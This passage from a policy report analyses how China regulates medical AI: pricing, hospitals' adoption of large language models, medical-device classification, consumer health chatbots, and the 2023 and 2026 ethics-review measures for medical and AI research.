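In a Xinhua report, hospital managers said that hospitals treat AI as an optional extra and have little reason to update it on a large scale if they can't charge for it. Managers of some local clinics added that their clinics see a limited range of diseases and that the running costs are too high. Yet the NHC wants nearly complete AI coverage in primary care by 2030.

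The policy keeps patients from paying more when a hospital buys new software, and it stops hospitals from raising their income by running every scan through AI. It also gives hospitals a reason to choose programs that save labour. But the price is the same however accurate the program is, so a hospital that pays for a better one gets no financial return unless the program also saves time or prevents costly mistakes.

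The price lists also help AI indirectly. Shanghai and Chongqing cut the fee for staining or copying a slide by 5 yuan if the hospital doesn't provide a digital image. Bian Xiuwu, a pathologist quoted by 环球网, expects the national rules on charging for digital slides to strengthen the data AI depends on. Hospitals would then have more images for training and testing AI software, even though they can't charge extra for using the software.

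The National Healthcare Security Administration has created billing codes for AI but deliberately set no extra price, so the lack of extra payment reflects preference more than capacity. CCTV's report describes the policy as applying "at the present stage", so it could change. Some doctors want the insurance authorities to study whether AI saves the insurance fund money and to pay for it accordingly. The 2025 opinions encourage local governments to develop supporting policies on pricing and payment, but the Administration was not among the five agencies that issued them. Unless it agrees to pay more, meeting the 2030 target will depend heavily on local budgets and on hospitals' willingness to buy software that brings in no extra income.

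## Large language models in hospitals

A large language model produces text in reply to text, so one model can write a doctor's notes, answer a patient's question and suggest a diagnosis. Chinese regulators wrote most of their clinical AI rules for programs that do a single task, such as finding lung nodules, but hospitals have adopted language models quickly.

### Adoption since early 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it for free, so a hospital could run it on its own servers without sending patient data to an outside company. *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, reports that about 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek models for diagnosis or decision support by that spring. These were only about 1% of China's hospitals, but they had adopted the models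 within a few months. Experts have since written an industry consensus on how medical institutions should deploy DeepSeek. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) lists it among the sources of ethical principles for the field.

Figures for individual hospitals show more about how much doctors use the models than a count of hospitals does. West China Hospital in Chengdu built a system called Huaxi Hongyi from more than 10 general models and over 50 specialised ones. Its record-writing agent, a program that works with little step-by-step instruction, produced more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). The hospital says this saved over 300,000 hours of paperwork, or about 16 minutes per record.

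Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital led the development of another model, Med-Go. It retrieves a patient's history during the consultation and offers suggestions in complicated cases. Duan Tao, who heads the obstetrics and gynaecology department, calls it a "third participant" in the room. By October 2026, 46 community health centres in the Pudong district and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere were using Med-Go. East Hospital was also developing over 40 agents for narrower tasks. China Daily took these figures from the hospital team and local government.

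Other hospitals work with technology companies. Zhang and colleagues list a triage and follow-up project between a Zhejiang University hospital and Alibaba Health, and a model that the China-Japan Friendship Hospital and Baidu developed to support decisions across several specialties. Shukun, which makes imaging software, has put an AI "digital doctor" into hospitals in Suzhou and Liangshan. 经济参考报 describes it as "持牌上岗" ("licensed and on duty"), which can't refer to a doctor's licence because software is not allowed to replace a doctor.

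### Why device law has trouble with a general model

DeepSeek does not release R1 for a specific medical use, so at release the model does not fall under medical device law and no one has to apply to register it.

A general-purpose language model acquires a medical purpose when a hospital connects it to patient records and writes instructions for it. The instructions might ask it to summarize a consultation or to list likely diagnoses. The hospital is then doing part of a device maker's work, but it may have no product to sell, and device registration is designed for products that will be sold.

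The hospital is still subject to device law. Using an unregistered Class II or Class III device can lead to confiscation, fines or suspension of business. Chambers reports that authorities have penalised the use of unregistered AI medical software, though it names no case. It found no publicly reported warnings or recalls specific to healthcare AI. A hospital therefore has some reason to worry about using a language model for diagnosis, but little guidance from past cases on what would count as a violation.

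Declaring a narrow purpose solves only part of the problem. A hospital can state that its system only drafts notes, but if the system has an ordinary chat window, a doctor can still paste in symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. A nodule detector can't be used this way. The declared purpose would be much more believable if the hospital replaced the chat window with a button that only produces a note.

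If the hospital applied for registration, the rule on adapted networks in the 2019 review points would call for a summary of R1's original dataset and testing. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but not its training data, so a hospital can't provide this information alone. Device law has a "master file" system, in which a company files its core algorithm materials separately and several product applications can refer to them. This could suit a general model well, because its developer would explain it once for many medical products. But DeepSeek would have to choose to take part, and it has little reason to if it doesn't sell a medical product.

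Updates are a further difficulty. Replacing R1 with a newer model changes the whole algorithm. For a registered device, that would usually require a new approval, but a hospital running an unregistered model can make the change at any time.

### Three deployments of one model

Suppose a hospital installs one copy of a DeepSeek model and uses it in three ways for a man with chest pain. When he describes the pain in the hospital's app, the model tells him which department to visit. It drafts the medical record from the audio of his consultation. It also uses his file to suggest to the doctor that the man may be having a heart attack. The table shows how the published rules apply to each use, though no regulator has ruled on this exact case.

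| | Drafting the record | Triage in the app | Diagnostic advice to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMPA (device law) | Not engaged | Not engaged if patients only describe symptoms | Engaged if the model analyses medical device data; otherwise probably not |
| NHC (medical practice) | Engaged | Engaged | Engaged |
| CAC (generative AI rules) | Not engaged, as the use is internal | Engaged, as the service is public | Not engaged, as the use is internal |

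Drafting medical records is paperwork, so the device regulator doesn't oversee it. The National Health Commission (NHC) does, because it oversees the hospital and the doctor who signs the record. But drafting can easily become diagnosis. If the model adds "probable angina" to a note in which the doctor never mentioned angina, it has given diagnostic advice, and a busy doctor may sign the note without noticing.

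Of the three uses, only triage involves the internet regulator, because the app is open to the public and its provider has filing duties. The NMPA is not involved as long as the man only types his symptoms, because patient complaints are not medical device data. If the app also reads a heart trace from his watch, it may count as a medical device, depending on what the trace is for and where it came from. The NHC still oversees the hospital that runs the app. It bans software from replacing doctors, so the app can direct the man to cardiology but can't treat him.

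The classification of a model that gives diagnostic advice depends on the data in the patient's file. A heart trace is device data, so a model that analyses it and suggests a diagnosis would be Class III while the algorithm is immature. If the file contains only the patient's complaints and a cardiologist's written conclusions, the 2021 classification guideline seems to leave the model outside device law. Chambers takes a broader view, describing decision-support systems as typically Class III when they involve diagnostic or treatment decisions. A cautious hospital would follow the broader view, because patient files nearly always include laboratory values or other device readings.

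Some rules for users also don't apply when a model falls outside device law. Hospitals using AI-assisted diagnosis systems that qualify as devices must follow trial specifications, which call for at least six months of training at a certified provincial base, over 20 hours of theory, and supervised work on more than 20 cases. As Chambers describes them, the specifications would not cover a text-only adviser that isn't a device. A doctor using one could therefore have less training in AI than a doctor using a registered imaging program, even though a language model can make mistakes on far more subjects.

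A patient's legal position also depends on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, he could claim against the hospital for a defect. If it is an ordinary product, the hospital is generally liable under product law only if it caused the defect, and otherwise his claim would be against the developer and seller. According to Chambers, Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether it is meant for sale, so it is unclear who the "producer" is when a hospital downloads a free model and adapts it.

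### The reported NMPA rules on large models

Rules from the NMPA could settle many of these questions, and 经济参考报 reported on 6 July 2026 that the agency had issued "医用大模型相关监管新规" ("new regulatory rules on medical large models"). The report is a single clause in an article about device companies, and it gives no title, document number or date of issue for the rules. The sentence begins with "近年来" ("in recent years"), so the rules may have been issued well before the article.

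No NMPA document that fits this description has been found, so the scope, legal force and tests of the reported document are unknown. The newspaper mentions it alongside a seven-ministry plan for digitising the pharmaceutical industry, and says that together they give direction on review, daily compliance and marketing. That could describe a binding rule, a technical guideline or a passage in a broader policy.

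The other documents from 2026 are poor matches. The NMPA's opinions on AI in drug regulation concern the agency's own work, and Cisema lists large language models among the tools the agency plans to use. The inspection points of November 2026 came out after the article and apply to AI devices in general. The national standard for AI devices also came out after the article, on 30 July 2026. It covers terminology and takes effect on 1 August 2027, according to Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*.

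Companies and lawyers also didn't seem to regard the matter as settled. Mao Xinsheng, Shukun's founder, told 经济参考报 for the same article that the industry still needed a clear and compliant path to approval. A month later Chambers still explained the classification and registration of AI software using the existing guidelines. An undated Chinese journal article, *医用人工智能大模型分类管理技术探讨* ("a technical exploration of classification management for medical AI large models"), draws on foreign experience to suggest how officials should decide whether such models are devices and, if so, which class they belong in. If the NMPA has rules that answer these questions, they have had little visible effect on how people in the field describe the law.

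### The first large-model devices

The NMPA has begun to deal with large models one product at a time. United Imaging Intelligence's chest-CT program was the first of these to enter the special review for innovative devices, and Chambers reported no further progress by August 2026. Whether the NMPA has since approved it is unconfirmed.

The company had 20 Class III certificates by July, according to 经济参考报, so it knows the process well. The product is also easier to regulate than a hospital chatbot because it analyzes one kind of scan for a stated purpose, which lets reviewers compare its findings with a reference diagnosis for each disease. Its approval would show that the CMDE can assess a large model with a defined medical use, but it would show much less about how the agency would handle a model that doctors can ask about anything.

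China may already have approved a product based on a language model. In May 2026, according to the Chambers guide, software from Deshi Bio became the world's first "LLM-based" program for chromosome analysis to receive a Class III certificate. The software helps specialists examine a patient's chromosomes for abnormalities. 经济参考报 confirms the approval and dates it to 20 May, but calls the product only diagnostic support software. The Chambers claim calls for some caution because it comes from the guide's chapter on market trends. That chapter reports that 12 AI-assisted diagnostic services entered the national insurance catalogue in April 2026, while the guide's legal chapter states that public insurance reimburses no AI healthcare product. An NMPA review summary would show what part, if any, a language model plays in Deshi's software.

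### Warnings, error rates and the shortage of doctors

In a JAMA commentary subtitled "Too Fast, Too Soon?", Zeng and colleagues warned that DeepSeek models can produce plausible but false statements. Some doctors may trust these statements too readily, while more careful ones have to spend time checking them, sometimes when a patient needs a quick decision. They also pointed out that a hospital that runs a model on its own servers becomes responsible for security, which many hospitals are poorly equipped to handle.

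The main attraction of installing a model locally is that it allows a hospital to follow Beijing's policy that "data remains within the hospital", as Chambers puts it. But the data are then only as safe as the hospital's own network, which a large teaching hospital can probably secure better than a county hospital.

Evidence on errors is much thinner than evidence on adoption. West China Hospital's figures cover the number of records and the hours saved, but not how many drafts contained a mistake. If one draft in 200 had a serious error, the 1.1 million records would include 5,500 of them, and if doctors caught nine out of ten, 550 would remain in patients' files. These rates are hypothetical, but a hospital could measure the real ones by having a second doctor compare a random sample of records with recordings of the consultations.

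Published accuracy figures often come from settings that are easier than real hospitals. Wang describes Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital, a simulation with 42 AI doctors in 21 specialties, where a single AI doctor worked through 10,000 virtual cases in a few days. Wang reports 93.06% accuracy on medical licensing questions, but an exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, while a real patient may forget a symptom or mention the important one last. Wang is enthusiastic about the project but thinks its value will depend on cooperation with human doctors, safety monitoring and a clear regulatory path.

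An early 2026 clinical ethics consensus on generative AI sets limits on the "hallucination rate", the share of outputs that contain invented or false statements. Chambers presents these limits as mandatory, but an expert consensus doesn't have the force of regulation. The limits would also mean little unless hospitals counted errors the same way. A wrong date in a patient's history and a wrong drug dose could each count as one hallucination.

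Supporters reply that the alternative to these models is often an overworked doctor. Zhang Haitao, one of Med-Go's main developers, told China Daily that the model gathers information and checks references so that doctors have more time to talk with patients and make judgements. It is also meant to help less specialised doctors with diagnosis. Wang cites misdiagnosis rates of 30–40% in primary care, a shortage of doctors, and rising demand from an ageing population. If those rates are roughly right, a model that makes mistakes could still improve care.

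The argument is strongest for record drafting. The doctor was at the consultation, so checking a draft takes less time than writing one and requires no new expertise. Diagnostic advice is harder to supervise because the doctors who need it most are the least able to recognise a bad suggestion. A cardiologist would quickly dismiss a wrong reading of chest pain, but a village doctor might not. Supervision is therefore weakest where the shortage makes AI most useful, unless a specialist elsewhere reviews the difficult cases.

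In a draft guide from June 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed that doctors must review and confirm every AI diagnosis or treatment plan and must not rely on AI blindly, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Patients would learn how far AI was involved in their care and could refuse it. At present, doctors have an explicit duty to disclose AI use only in limited situations, such as before AI-assisted surgery or invasive examinations, according to Chambers. Hospitals could easily respect a patient's refusal of a single diagnostic program, but this would be harder where the same model drafts the notes, retrieves the history and checks the prescriptions. The committee took comments until 24 June, and the guide's final form is unconfirmed.

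### Consumer health chatbots

When patients use a chatbot at home, there may be no doctor to check the answer. The Ping An group runs one of the largest online health services in China. Wang reports that it has 373 million registered users and 13 million subscribers, and the second figure is probably a better guide to regular use. The service offers consultations by text, voice and video, and some of its AI avatars imitate real specialists. Developers train these avatars on general medical knowledge and then on the doctor's publications and social media posts, and the doctor helps refine them.

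These avatars come close to breaking the NHC's rules on online care, which bar software from impersonating a doctor or providing care in a doctor's place. A clear label and the doctor's consent would help distinguish an avatar from an impostor, but they wouldn't settle whether its answers amount to medical care.

Most useful chatbot answers about symptoms fall between general advice and diagnosis. A chatbot that explains that chest pain has many causes is giving information, while one that tells a user, "You have angina, take this drug," has diagnosed and prescribed. An answer such as "Pain like yours can come from the heart, so go to hospital now" names no disease, but it still assesses the user's symptoms, and a wrong assessment could be fatal.

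A chatbot that works only from typed symptoms falls outside Chinese device law, even if it names a disease. The definition of assisted decision-making in the 2019 review points leaves another gap, because it mentions only help for medical staff, while a consumer chatbot helps patients. Chambers interprets the wider body of rules as allowing AI to support decisions by patients as well as professionals. The NMPA could likewise treat patient-facing advice as assisted decision-making, but its published definition doesn't require this.

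Ping An reports that its service is over 99% accurate in triage and over 95% accurate in supporting diagnosis. Wang repeats these figures without examining how they were measured. A program can have high overall accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. If 100 of every 10,000 users had an emergency, a chatbot that told everyone to book a routine appointment would be right 99% of the time but miss every emergency. A device reviewer would ask for the share of emergencies the program catches.

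The internet regulator's requirements partly address health information. Zhang and colleagues explain that two national standards cover generative AI that deals directly with patients, one on the security of the service and the other on training data. Providers must look for false or misleading medical content in their training data, control unreliable answers during sampling tests, and label AI-generated content. These checks can catch a chatbot that recommends a fake cancer cure, but the requirements don't include the kind of clinical trial that would show how often a chatbot fails to recognise a heart attack.

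According to Chambers, the CAC and MIIT lead joint enforcement campaigns but in practice defer to specialist regulators such as the NMPA on healthcare. This works for products the NMPA regulates, but its rules exclude chatbots that read only typed descriptions of symptoms. If the CAC also defers to the NMPA on these chatbots, no regulator tests the quality of their medical advice.

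## Ethics review, from hospital committees to AI developers

Device registration and the CAC's filings cover products that are ready, or nearly ready, for users. Ethics review happens earlier, when a committee inside an institution, or one working for it, reads a plan for research or development and decides whether the work may begin. Chinese hospitals use these committees to protect patients who take part in research. In 2023 the government extended this kind of review to science and technology in general, and in 2026 it issued a version for AI developers.

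### How hospitals review research on people

The current rules for hospitals are the *Measures for the Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving People*, which the NHC and three other agencies issued in February 2023. They cover studies of people and studies that use only people's samples or data, including health records. Training an algorithm on stored CT scans therefore counts as research involving people, even if the team has no contact with patients.

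Universities, research institutes and hospitals at the secondary level or above must have an ethics committee if they do such research. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in fields such as medicine, bioethics and law, and people from outside the institution. If a hospital's own committee can't handle a study, the hospital may use a regional committee or the committee of another hospital of at least the same level.

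Researchers submit their plan, the consent form, proof of where the data came from and a statement of any conflicts of interest. The committee has 30 days to give its opinion, and more than half of all members must support a decision. The committee may not put expected benefits to science or society ahead of participants' safety. During a study, it reviews the work at least once a year and can suspend or stop it.

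Participants normally sign a consent form, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The form must explain the risks and how the researchers will use the data, including whether they will share or reuse them. If the research changes substantially in a way that concerns the participants, the researchers must ask for consent again. This requirement can be awkward for AI developers, who often want to use participants' scans later for a different product.

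Article 32 exempts some studies from review altogether, including studies of anonymised data and of lawfully obtained public data. To qualify, a study must not physically harm anyone or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. *Challenges and Implementation Suggestions for Exemption from Ethical Review* (2023) explains that the exemption can let committees spend their limited time on high-risk research. In *医疗机构施行免除伦理审查的可行性探析* (2024), Gong Xinyuan and colleagues at a hospital in Tianjin describe the exemption as the first of its kind in China and discuss the difficulties of applying it.

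The condition about commercial interests matters most for medical AI. A university team that studies anonymised scans out of scientific interest can probably use the exemption, but a company that wants to sell a nodule detector probably can't. The measures don't define commercial interests, so it is unclear whether a hospital can use the exemption to build a research model that it might later license.

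A hospital that supplies scans to a company must also understand the whole project and put it through ethics review. It must agree in a contract how the company may use the data, and check at the end that the company disposes of the data properly.

### Which medical AI work needs review

The table applies the medical measures to five common situations. Its answers are interpretations of the text, because the measures come with no official list of AI examples.

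| Activity | Ethics review under the medical measures? |
|---|---|
| A hospital tries out an unapproved detector on patients | Yes |
| A hospital gives anonymised scans to a company that is building a product | Probably, because of the commercial interest |
| University researchers study anonymised scans with no company involved | Probably exempt |
| A hospital uses a registered detector in everyday care | No |
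| The same hospital studies how many nodules its doctors miss with the detector | Yes, unless the data qualify for the exemption |

Under the rules in the last two rows, a hospital can use a detector on thousands of patients without asking its ethics committee, because everyday care is not research. Yet it may need the committee's approval to study the detector's errors. The extra work is usually modest, but it falls on the hospitals that try to find out how well their software performs, and regulators have very little of this information.

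Language models are harder to classify because hospitals often adapt them. The 2026 AI measures cover AI research and technology development that may create ethical risks, for example to life and health. A hospital is probably doing technology development if it retrains a DeepSeek model to suggest diagnoses, but probably not if it uses the model unchanged to tidy up notes. Writing detailed instructions for the model falls somewhere in between.

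Local rules can go further and extend ethics review to deployment. Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued guidance in December 2024 that lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need ethics review. Taken literally, the guidance would cover every hospital in the city that uses a scan-reading program, which is probably more than officials intended.

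### The August 2026 guideline on medical imaging

On 28 August 2026, the science ministry announced a guideline on research into AI medical imaging, written by the medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee. It covers every stage from basic algorithm research to clinical testing and use in hospitals. The guideline is expert advice and sets no penalties.

The guideline's consent rules are stricter than the exemption in the medical measures. Researchers may skip consent for old scans only if the patients had already signed a consent form, the scans are anonymised and an ethics committee confirms that the study meets the medical measures. The committee therefore sees the project in any case. Patients must also be able to withdraw their consent, but the guideline doesn't explain how this applies to a model already trained on a patient's scan. The scan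 itself is easy to delete, but removing its influence may require retraining the model.

Other provisions deal with weaknesses specific to AI. Researchers must label synthetic images, which a computer generates to supplement real scans, and may not use them to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review. They should test the algorithm across machines, hospitals and groups of patients, as in device registration, and measure bias at each stage. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) emphasises that doctors keep the final decision.

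The most useful addition concerns the period after a model enters use. Committees that follow up on a project should check for performance drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, and for new problems after updates. Doing this well would help fill the gap in monitoring after device approval. But a committee that meets to read documents would need regular figures from the hospital's radiology department, and the guideline does not specify who should collect them.

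### The 2023 measures for all science and technology

Chinese ethics review moved beyond medicine in stages. Gu Yang, You Pengfei and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, describe this shift in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may have to set up their own ethics committees"). From 2019 the government issued policies on the ethics of science, including a plan for a national ethics committee, but most were too general for a company to apply.

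The *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* have been in force since 1 December 2023. The science ministry issued them with nine other bodies, including the National Health Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. They require ethics review for research on people or animals, as in medicine, and for other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Algorithm development can fall into this second category.

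Organisations working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically "sensitive" areas, which the measures do not list. Committees need at least seven members, as in hospitals, and some must come from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of the members present must vote in favour for a project to be approved.

The measures also introduced expert re-review, in which a panel organised by government checks the decision of an institution's own committee. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, 2024) describes this as a new model for research with greater ethical risks. Re-review applies to seven listed activities. Four are in the life sciences, including growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and clinical research on brain implants for neurological or psychiatric illness. The other three concern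 AI and related systems, so the state had already decided in 2023 which AI projects needed an outside check.

### The 2026 AI measures, step by step

The *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, which took effect on 20 March 2026, apply the general measures to AI. To see how the procedure works, suppose a private company plans to develop software that adjusts diabetic patients' insulin doses without a doctor's approval for each change.

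The company first needs an ethics committee, because insulin dosing is almost certainly a sensitive research area. Geopolitechs writes that all companies engaged in AI development must have one, but the text of the rules refers back to the general measures, which require a committee only for research in sensitive areas. Some companies with no medical products have also set up committees, including the social app Soul in June 2026 (澎湃新闻, *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新*, 2026).

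If the company has no committee, or its committee lacks the necessary skills, it can hire an ethics review and service centre. Provincial authorities and ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations. The centres need full-time staff and also offer training and advice, which could help small companies that can't easily find seven qualified people.

The project leader then submits a plan that explains how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the company will test the product and who will use it. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The committee decides which procedure to use. Two members can do a simplified review of projects with no more risk than everyday life, but the insulin software needs a meeting of at least five members, with experts in fields such as AI, ethics and law.

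The committee considers six subjects:

| Subject | What it might ask about the insulin software |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do the benefits justify the risk of a wrong dose? |
| Fairness | Do the training data include older patients and different regions? |
| Control and reliability | Can the patient or doctor override a dose? |
| Transparency | Does the company explain what the software does and where it may fail? |
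| Accountability | Do the logs show why the software chose each dose? |
| Privacy | How does the company protect glucose readings and other health data? |

These are sensible questions, but the measures set no minimum score or standard test for any of them. Two committees could reach different decisions on the same software without either breaking the rules.

The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and can extend this period in complicated cases. The company has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee or centre that made the decision.

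The insulin software also needs expert re-review because it is a highly autonomous system that makes decisions affecting health. MIIT's explanation of the measures, published in April 2026, lists the three kinds of project that require it:

- human–machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
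- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks

All three have the same wording as in the 2023 list. A private company applies to its provincial authority, while central state-owned companies apply to the relevant ministry. Under the general measures, the panel has at least five experts, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. None of them may sit on the committee that made the first decision. The panel reports within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

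| Stage | Ordinary project | Listed project |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 30 days | 30 days |
| Expert re-review | None | 30 days |
| Follow-up reviews | Normally at most 12 months apart | Normally at most 6 months apart |
| Emergency procedure | 72 hours | 36 hours before re-review |

Without extensions, the insulin project could therefore get through both reviews in about two months. Registering the finished product with the NMPA would take far longer and require much more evidence.

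Violations can lead to penalties, but the measures contain no fines of their own. They refer to existing laws, such as the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, so officials would have to find a provision in one of these that fits the violation.

### The exemption from expert re-review

Under Article 26, a listed project may skip expert re-review if it is already subject to registration, filing or administrative approval and the authority treats ethics as a condition of approval or part of its supervision. The article names deep synthesis (AI-made images, audio and video), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services, all of which the CAC already regulates.

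The 2023 general measures had a narrower exemption, which referred to "administrative approval and other regulatory measures" but not to registration or filing. The AI measures mention both, which makes it much easier for online services to avoid a second review. They don't specify how carefully the other authority has to examine ethics.

MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden, which is reasonable if the CAC asks the same questions an expert panel would. But a panel reviews a project during development, while a company normally files for a public service once it has something to offer. By then, it has made most of its decisions about data and design.

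The exemption covers only the second review, so the company's own committee must still approve the project. Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The measures do not require this, although the CAC could ask for proof under its own rules.

It is less clear whether registering a medical device would replace expert re-review. Article 26 doesn't name device registration, but its list is open-ended. The 2019 review points excluded AI ethics from the CMDE's technical review, which suggests that registration would not replace re-review. A maker could reply that a trial on patients already needs an ethics committee's approval. The insulin company would be wise to apply for re-review.

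### What changed after the public draft

MIIT published a draft for comment in August 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The list of three activities and the exemption for filed services stayed the same, but several other provisions changed.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
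|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | Organisations whose research is in a sensitive area |
| Risks to assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Service centres | No rule against doing both reviews of one project | May not do both |
| Privacy | No separate heading | A separate subject of review |
| Laws for penalties | Science and technology progress law, and others | Also names the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |

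Most of these changes make the measures stricter. Under the draft, a company could have argued that it lacked the means to set up a committee, but the final text makes the duty depend on the company's research. The rule on service centres also stops a centre from checking its own decision, which it would have little reason to fault. The final text also requires the application to include early-warning measures and an emergency plan.

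In the risk assessment, by contrast, the final text drops the draft's requirement that applicants consider "misuse, and abuse" of the technology and mentions only the risks of its expected application. Most of the danger from the insulin software comes from expected use, but many of the worst risks of a general-purpose model come from people who use it in ways the developer never intended, such as to write malware or plan an attack.

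A committee can still ask about misuse under the broader headings of human well-being and control, but a developer no longer has an explicit duty to raise it. MIIT does not mention the change in its explanation. Officials may have wanted to reduce the burden on companies, or decided that nobody could list every way to misuse a general model. A narrower duty to assess foreseeable misuse would have addressed the second concern.

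### Would a frontier developer need outside review?

A company that trains a frontier model in China would almost certainly need approval from its own ethics committee, because a model with so many uses may affect public order as well as health. It would also need expert re-review only if its work fit one of the three descriptions on the list, none of which mentions computing power, general capability, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

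The second item is the most likely to cover frontier models. A chatbot with millions of users can influence what people think about politics, and a model that writes persuasive text could help someone organise a campaign. But a public chatbot is also a generative AI service that needs a filing with the CAC. If the CAC's supervision covers ethics, the developer can skip expert re-review for a model that this item covers.

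The third item could apply to AI agents. An agent that controls vehicles or treats patients would fit, but the item covers systems "for" risky situations, and a general agent that can write code, send emails and run a laboratory robot has no single intended situation. Device law has the same difficulty with general models. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so a broad interpretation might include an agent for attacking or defending computer networks, though the CSET translation uses "safety".

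The first item seems to be meant for closer connections between people and machines, such as brain–computer interfaces, but it might also cover companion chatbots that strongly affect users' emotions. Xinhua named emotional dependence as one of the growing risks behind the 2026 pilot programme, so officials are aware of the problem. They have not explained whether a conversation can count as "fusion".

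The CAC's generative AI rules don't cover internal research, so a company that uses a model only internally would have no filing to rely on for the exemption from expert re-review. If the model could mobilise public opinion, it would need that re-review even before anyone outside the company could use it. On paper, an unreleased model could therefore get more outside ethics review than a public one.

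Under the general measures, the institution's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. A developer's committee could wrongly conclude that an internal model has no influence on public opinion and approve it without involving the government. Officials could discover the mistake later only if they learned about the project.

### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot of the new procedure, to run from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that already had national AI pilot zones. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as an effort to put the new framework into operation. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province would nominate one or two cities and carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects.

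The pilot was also meant to produce more than five standards, a database of ethical problems and new technical tools. MIIT planned to check progress every month. Cities would submit reports at the end, and the best performers would receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards encourage cities to take part, but also to report success, because a city that found serious faults in its own committees might look worse than one that hadn't checked.

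The target of three expert reviews is low for a province with many AI companies. Officials may have wanted to study a few cases carefully first, or they may have expected few projects to need re-review once the exemption applied. The Beijing News reported that MIIT told reporters on 26 August that it was organising review work in several cities. No results had come to light by early December, so it is not known how many projects the panels examined or whether they rejected any.

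### Can institutions review themselves?

The obvious objection to this system is that a company's committee depends on the company, which appoints its members and pays for its staff and offices. If the committee stops a project, colleagues may lose months of work and the company may fall behind its competitors.

There are good arguments for reviewing projects inside the institution. Insiders understand the technology, can ask for details that a company would not willingly share with outsiders, and can raise problems while engineers still have time to fix them. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), an article in the Xinmin Evening News, argues that committees can make ethics part of an organisation's structure and daily work through guidance, supervision and training. An outside regulator would also need a great many experts to review every AI project in China.

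Hospitals provide the longest record of how such committees work, and it is mixed. Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监管局) reported in 2024 that institutions had interpreted the same provisions of the 2016 rules on biomedical research differently and lacked uniform procedures and standards. The city wrote a local standard in 2020 to address this and replaced it in 2024. The regulator did not report how many poor decisions resulted from these problems.

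Expertise is another weakness. In August 2026 Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told China Science Daily that committees' abilities were still uneven. Since members can't know every new field, Liu recommended that committees without the right expert at least hire an independent adviser. *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析* (Hu Lanlan and colleagues, 2025), from a military hospital in Chongqing, similarly recommends that software engineers and computer scientists take part in reviewing medical AI research.

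These are informed opinions from people inside the system, and none measures how often a committee approved something it should have refused. They suggest that independence is only part of the problem, because even a completely independent committee can miss a fault it doesn't understand. By contrast, AI companies' committees can easily find people who understand the algorithm, but those people often work for the company.

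Hospital committees also face more outside pressure than AI developers' committees do. Journals must check that a committee approved a medical study before they publish it, while an AI developer may have no plans to publish its research. Local health authorities can punish a hospital whose committee has unqualified members or skips follow-up reviews, and they must publish their decisions. A hospital committee often reviews another organization's product, so the hospital may lose little by refusing it, whereas an AI developer's committee usually reviews the company's own product.

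AI may relieve some of the shortage of ethics reviewers. In July 2026 developers launched version 2.0 of Yijian, an AI system for ethics review that now focuses on medical AI. Wang Guoyu, an expert at the launch, told CCTV News that the system considers both traditional ethical questions and those that AI creates. The CCTV News report gave no figures on how often the system's judgements agree with those of a good committee.

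The government's main answer to the objection is re-review by a panel of experts. The panel's members can't come from the original committee and must declare their interests, so they are more independent than that committee. The panel can also ask the committee and the researchers for explanations. Re-review is a real check on the projects that reach it, and it should discourage committees from approving a risky project without good reasons.

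But the panel mainly examines documents that the company and its committee have prepared. It judges whether the first decision was lawful and reasonable, and the rules do not require it to test the model. It must also consider the needs of technological development and China's circumstances, which could make it reluctant to delay an important project. Without its own test results, a panel reviewing a frontier model would struggle to notice a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or left out of the documents.

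## The algorithm registry and the filing of generative AI services

The exemption from expert ethics review is based on the assumption that the CAC already examines recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The CAC has done this through an algorithm registry since 2022 and through a separate filing for generative AI services since 2023. It designed both to control what reaches the public online, so they affect a health chatbot much more than a program that reads scans for doctors.

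### What companies file under the 2022 rules

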